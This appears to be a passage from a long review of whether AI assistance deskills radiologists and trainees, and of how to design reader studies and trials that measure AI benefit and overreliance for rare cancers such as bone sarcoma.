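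Related studies in radiology don't establish whether working with AI erodes existing skill. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) tested eight trainees, who were still acquiring their skill. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected fewer of an AI system's findings after a year of use, but did not measure how well the radiologists read without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support, but this could reflect a temporary lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill.

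Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 for a review that could include studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI. Of the nine studies the review mainly relies on, only the Polish one measured such performance. Sánchez chose studies selectively, so others may well exist, but the evidence on qualified radiologists is clearly very thin. None of the studies described here has measured deskilling on rare tumours, so for now the case for deskilling there rests largely on an analogy with colonoscopy.

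### From live video to stored scans

A lapse of attention should do less damage when a radiologist reads a scan than during a colonoscopy. A colonoscopist has to steer around folds, wash the bowel wall and decide how long to look at each part. A missed polyp is out of sight once the camera has moved on, but a scan stays on file, so the radiologist or a colleague can read it again.

The radiologist can also read the whole scan before opening the AI output. A colonoscopist would need a second pass through the bowel to do the same. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of lung nodule detection on CT, argues that reading first preserves radiologists' skills because they do the entire interpretation themselves. This is reasonable, but the analysis did not measure skill over time. Reading first took an average of 78 seconds longer per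 scan, although the difference was not statistically significant, and a busy department may not want to spend the extra time.

A stored scan helps only if someone looks again. The English mammography readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment had the whole image in front of them but still missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. Colonoscopists also seem to search less actively with AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they watched colonoscopy with AI. If the Polish decline was real, weaker searching is the part of it most likely to apply to radiology.

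### Common polyps and rare tumours

The two tasks differ even more in how often doctors get to practise them. At the Polish detection rate before AI, a doctor who performs 200 colonoscopies finds adenomas in about 57 patients, while a general radiologist sees about five bone sarcomas in a career. The colonoscopy results are therefore poor evidence about skill at diagnosing sarcomas.

The colonoscopy results are better evidence about the everyday habit of checking the edges of bones, which resembles a colonoscopist's search of the bowel wall. Whether AI could weaken this habit probably depends on the type of software. A tool like Li and colleagues' bone tumour model leaves the search to the radiologist. Software that marks fractures on every X-ray is much more like AI for colonoscopy. A radiologist who relies on it might look less carefully at the rest of the bone, where the tool may not mark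 the faint swelling of an early osteosarcoma.

General radiologists would also find it harder than colonoscopists to notice their own decline, because they rarely get comparable feedback on sarcomas. Colonoscopists find adenomas in about a quarter of their patients, and laboratories check what they remove, so a falling detection rate can show up within months. This feedback may even help them learn from AI. In *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' judgements of polyp type with laboratory results over several years, and they describe the outcome as upskilling.

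The doctors in these studies had also used AI only briefly compared with the length of a career, about three months for the Polish doctors and up to three years for the Japanese doctors. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Accounting is very different from radiology, but a radiologist who qualifies today could work with AI for 30 years, and no colonoscopy study has lasted long enough to show how that would affect their skills.

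## Radiology trainees who learn with AI

Radiology trainees may now use AI from their first week, so they could fail to acquire skills that older colleagues learned without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling". It also describes "mis-skilling", in which people learn something false from wrong AI output. For example, one bone tumour model often called giant cell tumours benign at other hospitals, and a trainee who learned from it could come to think these tumours look harmless.

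Future general radiologists need to learn to notice a faint change in a bone and to doubt an easy explanation for it. Researchers have to test trainees without AI to find out whether they have learned to do this.

### Scores with the AI switched on

Many studies measure trainees' performance only while they have AI help. In *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* (Vuskov, Hermans and colleagues, 2025), four trainees read 50 knee scans alone and then, four weeks later, with a model. In the second session, the reporting form already contained the model's answer for each condition, which the trainees could keep or change. The two first-year trainees, who had never read a knee MRI before the study, were more accurate with the model. The two final-year trainees were more sensitive and 10% faster with it.

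A first-year trainee could have improved in this way just by leaving the form unchanged. A third session without the model would have shown whether the trainees had learned anything from using it.

The same limit applies to the study by Savardi and colleagues, in which eight trainees rated the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. They made smaller errors with AI than without it, but the researchers did not test them alone afterwards. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RADHawk, a tool that suggests relevant knowledge while a trainee reports a scan. Trainees using it saved 162 seconds per case and scored 14% higher for accuracy, but these gains were also measured only while they had the tool. The Munich trainees could likewise see GPT-4.1's suggestions when they made their gains.

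### Tests without the AI

An experiment on chest X-rays found no lasting benefit from reading with AI. Eight radiology trainees first read 150 X-rays alone, looking for five kinds of abnormality, including lung nodules. Half of them then read 200 more with AI as a second reader, while the other half read the same 200 without it. The AI group detected 53% of the abnormalities and the other group 43%. When both groups read a final 150 X-rays alone, the AI group detected 44% and the other group 46%.

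The AI group had plainly lost its ten-point lead but had not clearly fallen behind. Four trainees per group are too few to rule out a small gain or loss. The inexperienced Norwegian colonoscopists similarly had better detection while using AI but showed no clear change after they stopped.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, found more encouraging results in two experiments with medical novices who were learning to diagnose lung cancer on CT. In the first, novices who had AI during training but not afterwards were right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for those who never had it. In the second, one group had AI for the first 15 of 30 practice cases. On the last 15, which everyone diagnosed alone, this group was 10 percentage points more accurate than novices who had never had AI and caught 10 percentage points more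 of the cancers.

In the first experiment, novices who trained with AI raised fewer false alarms than the group without AI, but their sensitivity was about five points lower (95% confidence interval 0 to 10 points lower). For a general radiologist deciding whether to refer a patient, the loss of sensitivity would matter more than the reduction in false alarms. The second experiment suggests the opposite effect on sensitivity, so the loss in the first may depend on how trainees use the AI, or it may be due to chance.

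He and colleagues also tested whether people who learn from the same AI make the same mistakes, which would make a second opinion less useful. They simulated panels of three novices and estimated how much accuracy each panel lost because its members' errors overlapped. In the first experiment, the loss was 0.06 without AI and 0.07 after training with it. In the second, it was 0.06 for novices who never had AI and 0.03 for those who had practised with it. These results provide little evidence that learning from the same AI makes people share more mistakes, at least over such a short period.

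Students taught with AI also did better in a seven-week course on lung nodules. In *Artificial intelligence-based graded training of pulmonary nodules*, Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 12 medical imaging students to ordinary teaching or teaching with AI. The AI group read each scan alone, looked at the AI's findings, then discussed the case with classmates and a teacher. The other group read and discussed scans, then corrected their errors against standard reports. Across weekly tests that everyone took without AI, the AI group detected 88.9% of nodules smaller than 5 mm, compared with 74.2% for the other group.

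The difference is large, but the test may have favoured the AI group. The two doctors who marked the nodules for the answer key had consulted AI results, so the key was less likely to include nodules that AI tends to miss. Students who had learned to find what AI finds would therefore score well. Six radiology trainees who took the same AI course also improved, but the study had no comparison group for them.

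### Four weeks later

A general radiologist who sees about five bone sarcomas in a 30-year career sees one every six years on average. What a trainee still remembers years after a course therefore matters much more than what they remember that afternoon.

In *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 ultrasound trainees to one of two 90-minute sessions on grading thyroid nodules, and tested them again after four weeks. In one session, the teacher showed how an AI system gave different answers for different images of the same nodule. The trainees had to explain the disagreement, choose the most representative image and decide on a grade themselves. The other session covered the same 20 cases without AI. The table shows how many of 20 new nodules the trainees graded correctly on their own.

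| Session | Before | Immediately after | Four weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With conflicting AI answers | 11.58 | 14.19 | 12.46 |
| Conventional | 11.50 | 12.50 | 11.73 |

The AI group had a clear lead immediately after the session. Four weeks later, it had kept about a third of its improvement, while the conventional group had kept about a quarter of a smaller improvement. The AI group's remaining lead of 0.73 nodules could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

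Only the AI group received prompts about comparing images, and those prompts might have worked just as well without any AI. Fu and colleagues credit the course as a whole rather than the AI's disagreements.

Longer follow-up is practical. In *Training on contrast-enhanced ultrasound LI-RADS classification for resident radiologists*, Dai, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested 45 trainees before a liver ultrasound course that did not involve AI, immediately after it and three months later. Even three months is short compared with the time between the sarcomas a general radiologist sees, so trainees would probably need refresher cases throughout their careers, however they first learned.

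### An analogy from software engineering

The clearest experimental evidence that AI can hinder learning comes from programmers, so it applies to radiology only by analogy. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two programming tasks that required a code library they had never used. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz a few minutes later, while the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

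The gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Engineers without the assistant made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned. If trainee radiologists learn in a similar way, AI could leave them least prepared for the cases it gets wrong.

The engineers' quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. The twelve who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged less than 40%. Another twelve, who asked it for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions, averaged 65% or more, about the same as the engineers without AI. But the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

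Radiology AI often leaves more of the work to the user than a coding assistant does. He and colleagues argue that a novice who sees a probability of cancer still has to think about it to reach a diagnosis, whereas people who use a language model for a task such as creative writing can copy and paste its output. The engineers could copy their assistant's code too. By that reasoning, software that drafts whole reports most resembles the coding assistant, because a trainee could approve a draft without working out what the scan shows. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly concludes from trials in several fields that the effect on learning depends on how people and AI divide the thinking.

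### A tutor with an archive of rare tumours

The strongest argument for AI in training is that trainees see too few rare tumours in ordinary work to learn from them. A trainee might finish without seeing an osteosarcoma, while the public collection of bone tumour X-rays contains 298. The opinion article *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) suggests that AI could also analyse thousands of a trainee's past readings, find patterns in the mistakes and build practice cases around them. A human teacher sees too few of any one trainee's cases to do this.

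Some evidence supports each part of this idea, though none comes from rare tumours. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 18 radiology trainees studied 3,000 labelled images of thyroid nodules, and their unaided accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.2%. They learned from the labels without AI, so a labelled archive alone may provide much of the benefit. However, the study had no comparison group. Across all 26 readers, who included doctors from other departments, sensitivity did not improve (70.2% before and 69.6% after).

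Software may also replace some of a teacher's time. Li and colleagues' review of radiology education describes a trial in which 12 trainees learned to grade breast ultrasound scans. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52 out of 100, those with an expert teacher 54, and those who studied alone 38. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, reports that practice with AI helped medical students find hip fractures but made no significant difference to how well they read chest X-rays. The students looking for fractures practised on 100 cases and those reading chest X-rays on only 15, and recognising one kind of fracture is also easier than reading chest X-rays.

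An archive of tumour X-rays would also need many ordinary ones, which hospitals have in abundance. Without them, trainees would get no practice at noticing a tumour among sprains and normal knees.

The argument against AI in training is that it removes the effort by which trainees learn. Wu warns that if AI does the difficult parts from the start, trainees will have fewer chances to struggle with a case, make a mistake and discover why. The programming trial supports this, but the radiology experiments do not show the same harm. The chest X-ray trainees learned as much with AI as without it.

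Many doctors share Wu's concern. In *From resistance to reliance*, a study of radiologists' trust in AI, participants feared that trainees who always had AI support would not develop diagnostic intuition, though they mostly described skill loss as a future problem. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports similar concern among specialists in lung procedures from ten countries, most of which had hardly begun to use AI in this field. Both papers report doctors' predictions rather than a measured loss of skill.

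The question also applies after training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced doctor can still be a novice at an unfamiliar condition. For example, a 50-year-old general radiologist seeing an adamantinoma for the first time could either learn from the AI's suggestion or just pass it on.

### Ways to preserve skill

Wu recommends that trainees interpret a scan before they see the AI's answer, and then compare the two. Lyu and colleagues' students learned well this way, but the chest X-ray trainees also read the scans first and kept no benefit. Lyu's students also had group discussions and a teacher to answer questions, which may matter more than the order. To separate the effect of order from the effect of teaching, researchers would have to assign some trainees to see the AI's answer before reading the scan and others to see it afterwards, teach both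 groups the same way, and then test everyone without AI.

**Sessions without AI.** Wu wants trainees to have regular opportunities to work without AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, also recommends training that preserves unaided skill, though the guidelines state that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers. None of the trials described here compared different amounts of AI-free work. Departments would probably have to schedule these sessions, because trainees in Savardi and colleagues' study asked for the AI's help in 70% of cases when they could choose.

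In their review, Li and colleagues recommend that trainees and teachers go through cases in which the AI disagreed with experts, and record why they would accept or reject its answer. They note that no randomised trial has evaluated this kind of teaching. Fu and colleagues' course was similar, but it used disagreements between the AI's own answers.

An Australian programme called BREAST already offers regular tests for mammography. Each year it releases a set of 60 mammograms, which radiologists read in about two hours and then receive detailed feedback on. *Radiologist Self-training* cites research in which practising every year improved performance by up to 30%, although radiologists who keep coming back may be unusually motivated.

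A similar set for general radiologists could mix three X-rays showing bone tumours with 57 ordinary ones. It would be a poor measure of any one person's skill, because a radiologist who misses 30% of such tumours would still find all three about a third of the time. It would be useful mainly as practice, since radiologists would see three tumours a year instead of the one every six years they see in ordinary work.

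## Reader studies and trials for benefit and overreliance in rare cancers

Three tumours are too few to test one radiologist, and studies of AI for rare tumours are similarly short of cases. Breast cancer is common enough for researchers to compare AI with ordinary practice in real patients, and the largest such trial is an example of good evidence of benefit.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, cancers that screening did not find and that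 doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's main aim of showing that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

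The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the two groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women. Based on these numbers and the published rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years. The next screening would have found some of them, and others might never have caused symptoms. Earlier detection may still have helped many of these women, but interval cancers are the better measure of how many dangerous cancers the radiologists missed.

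The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it cannot separate the effect of using AI to help detect cancers from that of using it to assign images to readers. Its main results also combine cancers the AI detected with those it missed, so they do not show how often radiologists over-relied on the AI.

### About one rare cancer a year

The two groups in the Swedish trial together had roughly 775 breast cancers. A cancer with one new case per 100,000 people a year would produce about one case a year among the same women. To collect as many cases of it in two years, researchers would have to enrol nearly 39 million people.

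Bone sarcomas are rare even among people who have an X-ray because of pain, who are more likely to have one than the general population. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which gives guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities, says a trial in ordinary practice may be impractical when a disease is so rare that the trial would need too many patients. The guidance allows a reader study with extra diseased cases as a substitute.

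In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 such studies of AI for cancer imaging. The median study had five or six readers and about 160 cases, and on average half the patients had cancer. Across the studies the reviewers could combine, sensitivity rose from 67% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity from 82% to 87%. But the reviewers had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies.

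### Why both readers and cases are samples

In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists read the same scans with and without AI. The researchers want to know how AI would affect other radiologists reading other patients' scans, so both the readers and the cases are samples from larger groups. Ten readers and 50 tumours give 500 pairs of readings, but the pairs are not independent. All ten readers will probably miss a tumour that is almost invisible, and a reader who ignores the software will gain nothing from it on any of the 50.

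A simple model splits the uncertainty in the average gain from AI into three parts:

Variance of the average gain = A ÷ R + B ÷ C + D ÷ (R × C)

R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. A is the variance of the gain between readers, B is the variance between cases, and D is the remaining variance. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error, assuming standard deviations of 10, 25 and 40 percentage points respectively. These give variances of 100, 625 and 1,600.

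| Readers | Tumours | Margin of error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | ±10 |
| 40 | 50 | ±8 |
| 10 | 200 | ±7 |
| 40 | 200 | ±5 |

Even with unlimited readers, a study of 50 tumours would have a margin of error of ±7 points. For the study in the first row, treating the 500 pairs of readings as independent would give ±4 points, less than half the correct margin. The FDA therefore recommends confidence intervals that account for variation among readers and among cases.

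When cases are limited, the most efficient design is for every reader to read all of them, which statisticians call a fully crossed design. The alternative is to divide the cases among groups of readers. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, by Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 61 readers from 17 countries covered 360 prostate scans, but each read only 60. This saved the readers a lot of work, and enough scans were easy to supply because the cancer is common. For a rare cancer, it would make more sense for every reader to read every rare tumour, and for the researchers to divide only the ordinary scans among them.

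### Reading the same scan twice

Readers may do better the second time they read a set of scans because they have had more practice or remember some of the cases. If everyone reads without AI first, any such improvement will look like a benefit of the AI. The sacral and uterine tumour studies had this weakness, as did the bone tumour study by Li and colleagues.

A crossover design largely separates the effect of AI from the effect of reading a case a second time. Half the readers start with AI and half without it, and they switch after a washout break. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time on a first reading without AI, and that AI and a second reading each add five points. Average accuracy is then 77.5% with AI and 72.5% without it, which correctly gives AI a five-point benefit.

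| Readers | First session | Second session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start without AI | 70% without AI | 80% with AI |
| Start with AI | 75% with AI | 75% without AI |

A study with only the top-row readers would show a gain of ten points, twice the true effect. Averaging both rows gives 77.5% with AI and 72.5% without it, a difference of five points.

The crossover fails if readers remember the AI's output. Readers who started with AI would then do too well in their later session without it, and the study would underestimate the benefit of AI. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two groups in the first session only, before anyone has seen a scan twice. This check is less precise because it compares different readers.

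The right length for a washout is uncertain. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) cites experiments in which observers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of a few minutes to a few days, and one in which a 50-day gap removed all conscious memory of them. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* warns that people may remember difficult cases for a long time, but also that their diagnostic criteria may change during a long gap. An unusual sarcoma is probably easier to remember than a normal knee scan, so two months would be safer than four weeks for rare tumours.

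Many researchers still use a fixed order. Haygood and colleagues found 68 experiments in two radiology journals in which memory could have affected the results. In 15 of them, every reader saw at least one of the compared conditions in the same order, and another 12 reports did not explain the order. The practice continues in studies of AI. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* (Novak, Hollowday and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for 18 clinicians to read 500 X-rays for fractures without AI, and then the same X-rays again with AI a month later.

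Having radiologists read cases first without AI and then with it is reasonable for software that they consult after forming their own opinion, as in the Munich study of GPT-4.1. But such a study needs a comparison group that takes a second look without AI.

Twilt and colleagues tested AI support in a large crossover study of a common cancer. Readers' average AUC rose from 0.882 without AI to 0.916 with it. The gain was 0.053 for the 27 non-experts and 0.018 for the 34 experts. Half of each reader's scans came with AI in the first session, so practice is unlikely to explain these gains. The AI alone scored 0.947, so the readers did not get the full benefit of its advice.

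### How common tumours are in the test

An enriched test set has many more tumours than ordinary practice, which affects how people search. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention, describes a laboratory experiment in which people looking for threatening objects missed about 20% of them when they were common and 40% when the same objects were rare.

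Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) then slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*). The added mammograms carried invented names, and the radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were real. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours.

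| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal work | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Test session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six readers in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in normal work, so those seven cannot have been especially hard to see. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, but its direction fits the usual explanation that people need stronger evidence before they report something they seldom see.

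The two settings also differed in that readers in the test session knew it was a test and that no patient would be affected. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but people may concentrate harder when they know someone is checking their answers. During normal work, only one radiologist saw each mammogram, so a few less able readers could have had a large effect on the results.

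Bone sarcomas are much rarer than any of the cancers in these experiments. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that players of a smartphone game about airport security were very poor at detecting the rarest objects, across millions of searches. The players were not radiologists and no patients were at risk, but a laboratory could not repeat the test with sarcomas because radiologists would have to read too many normal X-rays.

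Because of the low-prevalence effect, enriched tests overestimate radiologists' sensitivity, both with and without AI. They could overestimate or underestimate the benefit of AI. If radiologists miss 12% of cancers in a test and 30% in practice, AI has more room to help in practice. But most alarms for a rare cancer are false in practice, unlike in an enriched test, so radiologists may learn to ignore them.

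The AUC may be less affected by prevalence. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research by David Gur's group in which prevalence did not change radiologists' AUC, probably because they changed how much evidence they required without becoming worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that compare AUCs, but the change in required evidence still affects decisions to refer patients or send them home.

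Researchers could reduce the problem by using the Boston method with AI. For example, 40 general radiologists could each receive five X-rays of sarcomas during a year, mixed with at least 500 ordinary ones. If the collection had 50 tumours, four radiologists would read each one, two with AI and two without. Each radiologist would see as many sarcomas in that year as they would normally see in a career. The software would also have to run on the ordinary X-rays, so that the test included its usual false alarms.

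This would be hard to organise. Evans and colleagues had to create false records for each case and stop the reports from entering the official system. It would be best done after an ordinary reader study, and only with software that had done well in that study.

### How many tumours a study needs

The approximate 95% margin of error for the sensitivity of one reader, or of the software alone, is:

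Margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the sensitivity and n the number of tumours. At a sensitivity of 80%, the margins are:

| Tumours | Margin of error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | ±25 |
| 34 | ±13 |
| 50 | ±11 |
| 100 | ±8 |
| 250 | ±5 |

The test by Shao and colleagues included 34 osteosarcomas, so a measured sensitivity of 80% would have been compatible with a true sensitivity of about 67% to 93%. Comparing aided and unaided readings of the same tumours is more precise, because each tumour acts as its own control. But 50 tumours would still be too few to compare results between several types of sarcoma.

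Overreliance is harder to measure. If the AI misses 20% of tumours, a set of 50 will include only ten missed tumours with which to test whether readers follow its mistakes. Adding readers would give a more precise estimate of how people respond to those ten, but they may not represent all the tumours the AI misses. Shao and colleagues' test included only two tumours that the AI missed.

An obvious solution is to choose more cases that the AI gets wrong, as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms. This gives a better estimate of what readers do when the AI is wrong, but misrepresents how the software performs overall. Suppose radiologists refer 92% of tumours that the AI detects and 40% of those it misses. They would refer 81.6% of all tumours if the AI missed its usual 20%, but 66% in a set where it missed half. They might also notice how often the AI was wrong and stop trusting it.

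The FDA recommends against choosing cases according to the software's performance. A study can follow this advice in its main test, to estimate the benefit, and then add a separate block of cases with extra AI mistakes at the end to study overreliance.

Because rare tumours are scarce, developers are also tempted to reuse the same test set. Each time they adjust the software after seeing its score, it may become better suited to those cases without improving on others. The FDA recommends drawing cases at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each case is used, recruiting new readers for each test, and keeping developers away from the images. Developers cannot be kept away from public collections such as the bone tumour X-rays from Radiopaedia, and a large general-purpose model may already have been trained on those images.

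### A study of general radiologists

The following design uses bone X-rays but would work for other rare tumours. It would need 45 general radiologists and 10 musculoskeletal tumour specialists, recruited from many hospitals. Novak and colleagues' fracture study planned to include only three general radiologists, too few to estimate the effect on that group.

| Cases | Number | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
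| Bone sarcomas, taken in order of diagnosis | 50 | Benefit, with the AI making mistakes at its real rate |
| Common tumours, such as metastases and osteochondromas | 50 | Whether AI makes readers suspect rare tumours too often |
| Harmless look-alikes and normal X-rays | 200 | False alarms |
| Extra sarcomas that the AI missed, in a separate block | 20 | Overreliance |

Hospitals should choose sarcoma X-rays taken before the diagnosis, ideally the first to show any sign of the tumour, because X-rays from a specialist centre often show a larger tumour that someone has already noticed. To find the 20 extra mistakes with software that misses 20% of sarcomas, researchers would have to run it on about 100 more sarcoma patients. The study would therefore need about 150 sarcoma patients in total, roughly a quarter of the number England sees in a year.

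The look-alikes need as much care. A study limited to biopsied lesions would leave out the obviously harmless ones that general radiologists see most often. Twilt and colleagues used at least three years of follow-up to confirm the absence of significant prostate cancer, and a study of bone lesions could do something similar. Readers should not know how many tumours to expect. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists this as a standard feature of a good reader study.

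Fifteen general radiologists would read the cases first with AI and then, two months later, without it. Another 15 would do the reverse. The specialists would also be split between these two orders. The last 15 general radiologists would read every case twice without AI, because readers sometimes change their answers on a second reading. In Twilt and colleagues' study, readers gave a different score with AI than without it in 33% of evaluations, and the AI probably did not cause all of those changes.

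A similar design has worked with another group of uncommon conditions. *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations* tested 36 ultrasound specialists from 32 hospitals on nine types of fetal brain malformation. The specialists worked without AI, with AI from the start, and with AI after forming their own view, and the researchers varied the order of these three methods. Each set of images had a balanced mix of the nine types.

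### Correct referrals, errors caused and errors corrected

For each X-ray, the readers would decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist and mark any area that worried them. Without the mark, a reader who referred the patient because of a harmless spot elsewhere on the bone would get credit for finding the tumour. The main outcomes would be the share of sarcomas correctly referred and the share of harmless cases referred unnecessarily. Whether readers named the tumour correctly would be a secondary outcome.

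AI corrects an error when a reader gets a case wrong alone but right with AI, and causes an error when the reverse happens. Both counts matter because two products with the same overall benefit can do very different amounts of harm. The table gives invented results for 30 general radiologists reading 50 sarcomas, after subtracting the changes that readers make without AI.

| Readings of sarcomas (out of 1,500) | Product A | Product B |
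| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly referred without AI | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Errors corrected with AI | 150 | 100 |
| Errors caused by AI | 60 | 10 |
| Correctly referred with AI | 1,290 | 1,290 |

Both products raise sensitivity from 80% to 86%, but six times as many readings change from a correct referral to a missed cancer with product A as with product B. A hospital would have good reason to prefer product B, but it could not see this difference from sensitivity alone.

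The results for each product should also show separately what readers did when the AI was right and when it was wrong. A hospital could then use these figures and the AI's error rate on local patients to work out whether that error rate was low enough for the AI to help.

### A remote specialist as the alternative

General radiologists can already send images to a specialist centre, so the useful comparison for a hospital may be AI against a remote specialist, or a remote specialist with AI against one without. The FDA accepts double reading by two clinicians as a comparison for software that radiologists use as a second reader.

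The study could estimate the effect of remote advice without another round of reading. General radiologists would mark the cases on which they would ask for help. The researchers would replace the radiologist's answer on each marked case with the unaided answer of a randomly chosen specialist from the study. The specialists who supply these answers must not also establish the correct diagnoses, or remote advice would look better than it is.

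This simulation would probably underestimate how well real specialists perform, because they can ask about the patient's history or request another scan. It would also leave out the delay before they reply. A better but more expensive version would send the difficult cases to specialists on duty and record how long they took to reply.

Remote specialists and AI software help with different mistakes. Suppose a general radiologist fails to refer ten sarcomas, six that they noticed but were unsure about and four that they overlooked. A remote specialist could correct only the six, because the radiologist would never ask about the others. Software that checks every X-ray could help with all ten. But Rozenberg and colleagues found that radiologists without specialist training misread tumours about three times as often as they overlooked something important. If this holds in ordinary practice and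 radiologists know when to ask, a fast specialist service might prevent more errors than AI.

### A trial in hospitals

A reader study cannot show whether patients reach a specialist sooner, because its readings do not affect any patient's care. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), recommends testing software in real use, particularly when it is hard to explain how the software reaches its answers. In a comment to the FDA, RSNA said that there are still relatively few prospective trials.

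For bone sarcoma, such a trial would be large but possible. Suppose general radiologists recommend referral on 70% of the first X-rays that show a sarcoma, and AI raises this to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a trial would need about 118 sarcomas in each group, or 236 in total. Recruiting enough patients would take about five months if every hospital in England took part, or about four years with hospitals serving a tenth of the population. For one of the rarest types, such as adamantinoma, even a trial covering the whole country would take about 40 years.

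The simplest design would assign whole hospitals to use AI or not, so that radiologists did not have to switch back and forth. This usually increases the number of patients a trial needs, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. Here the increase would be small, since most hospitals would contribute only a few sarcomas. Researchers could find missed tumours by checking the national cancer registry for patients diagnosed later and looking up their earlier X-rays.

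The hospitals without AI should still run the software, but hide its output from the radiologists. The researchers could compare how often radiologists in the two groups referred the patients whose tumours the AI missed. A lower referral rate in the hospitals with AI would be direct evidence of overreliance in practice. If the software misses 20% of tumours, each group would have only about 24 of these patients, so the trial could detect a very large effect but not a moderate one.

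### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The FDA's 2022 guidance is advisory, but some related requirements are binding. US regulations require makers of medical image analyzers, one class of software, to show that the software improves readers' performance in the intended patients. The guidance recommends choosing readers who represent the future users. It also recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity from an explicit decision, such as whether to recall a patient, rather than from a score that researchers later convert into a decision.

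Companies may struggle to meet these standards for rare tumours. If they collect cases from several countries, the FDA asks them to explain why foreign patients and medical practice are similar enough to those in the United States. The guidance covers only software that detects abnormalities, so it excludes products that give the probability that a known lesion is malignant. The FDA advises makers of those products to ask the agency what evidence they need.

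The FDA recommends reporting results by the type, size and location of the lesion, but expects a study to be large enough for a firm conclusion about a subgroup only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. A company could therefore test a general bone tumour product mostly on common tumours and report a weak, uncertain result for sarcomas. It could also report these results without showing what readers did when the software was wrong.

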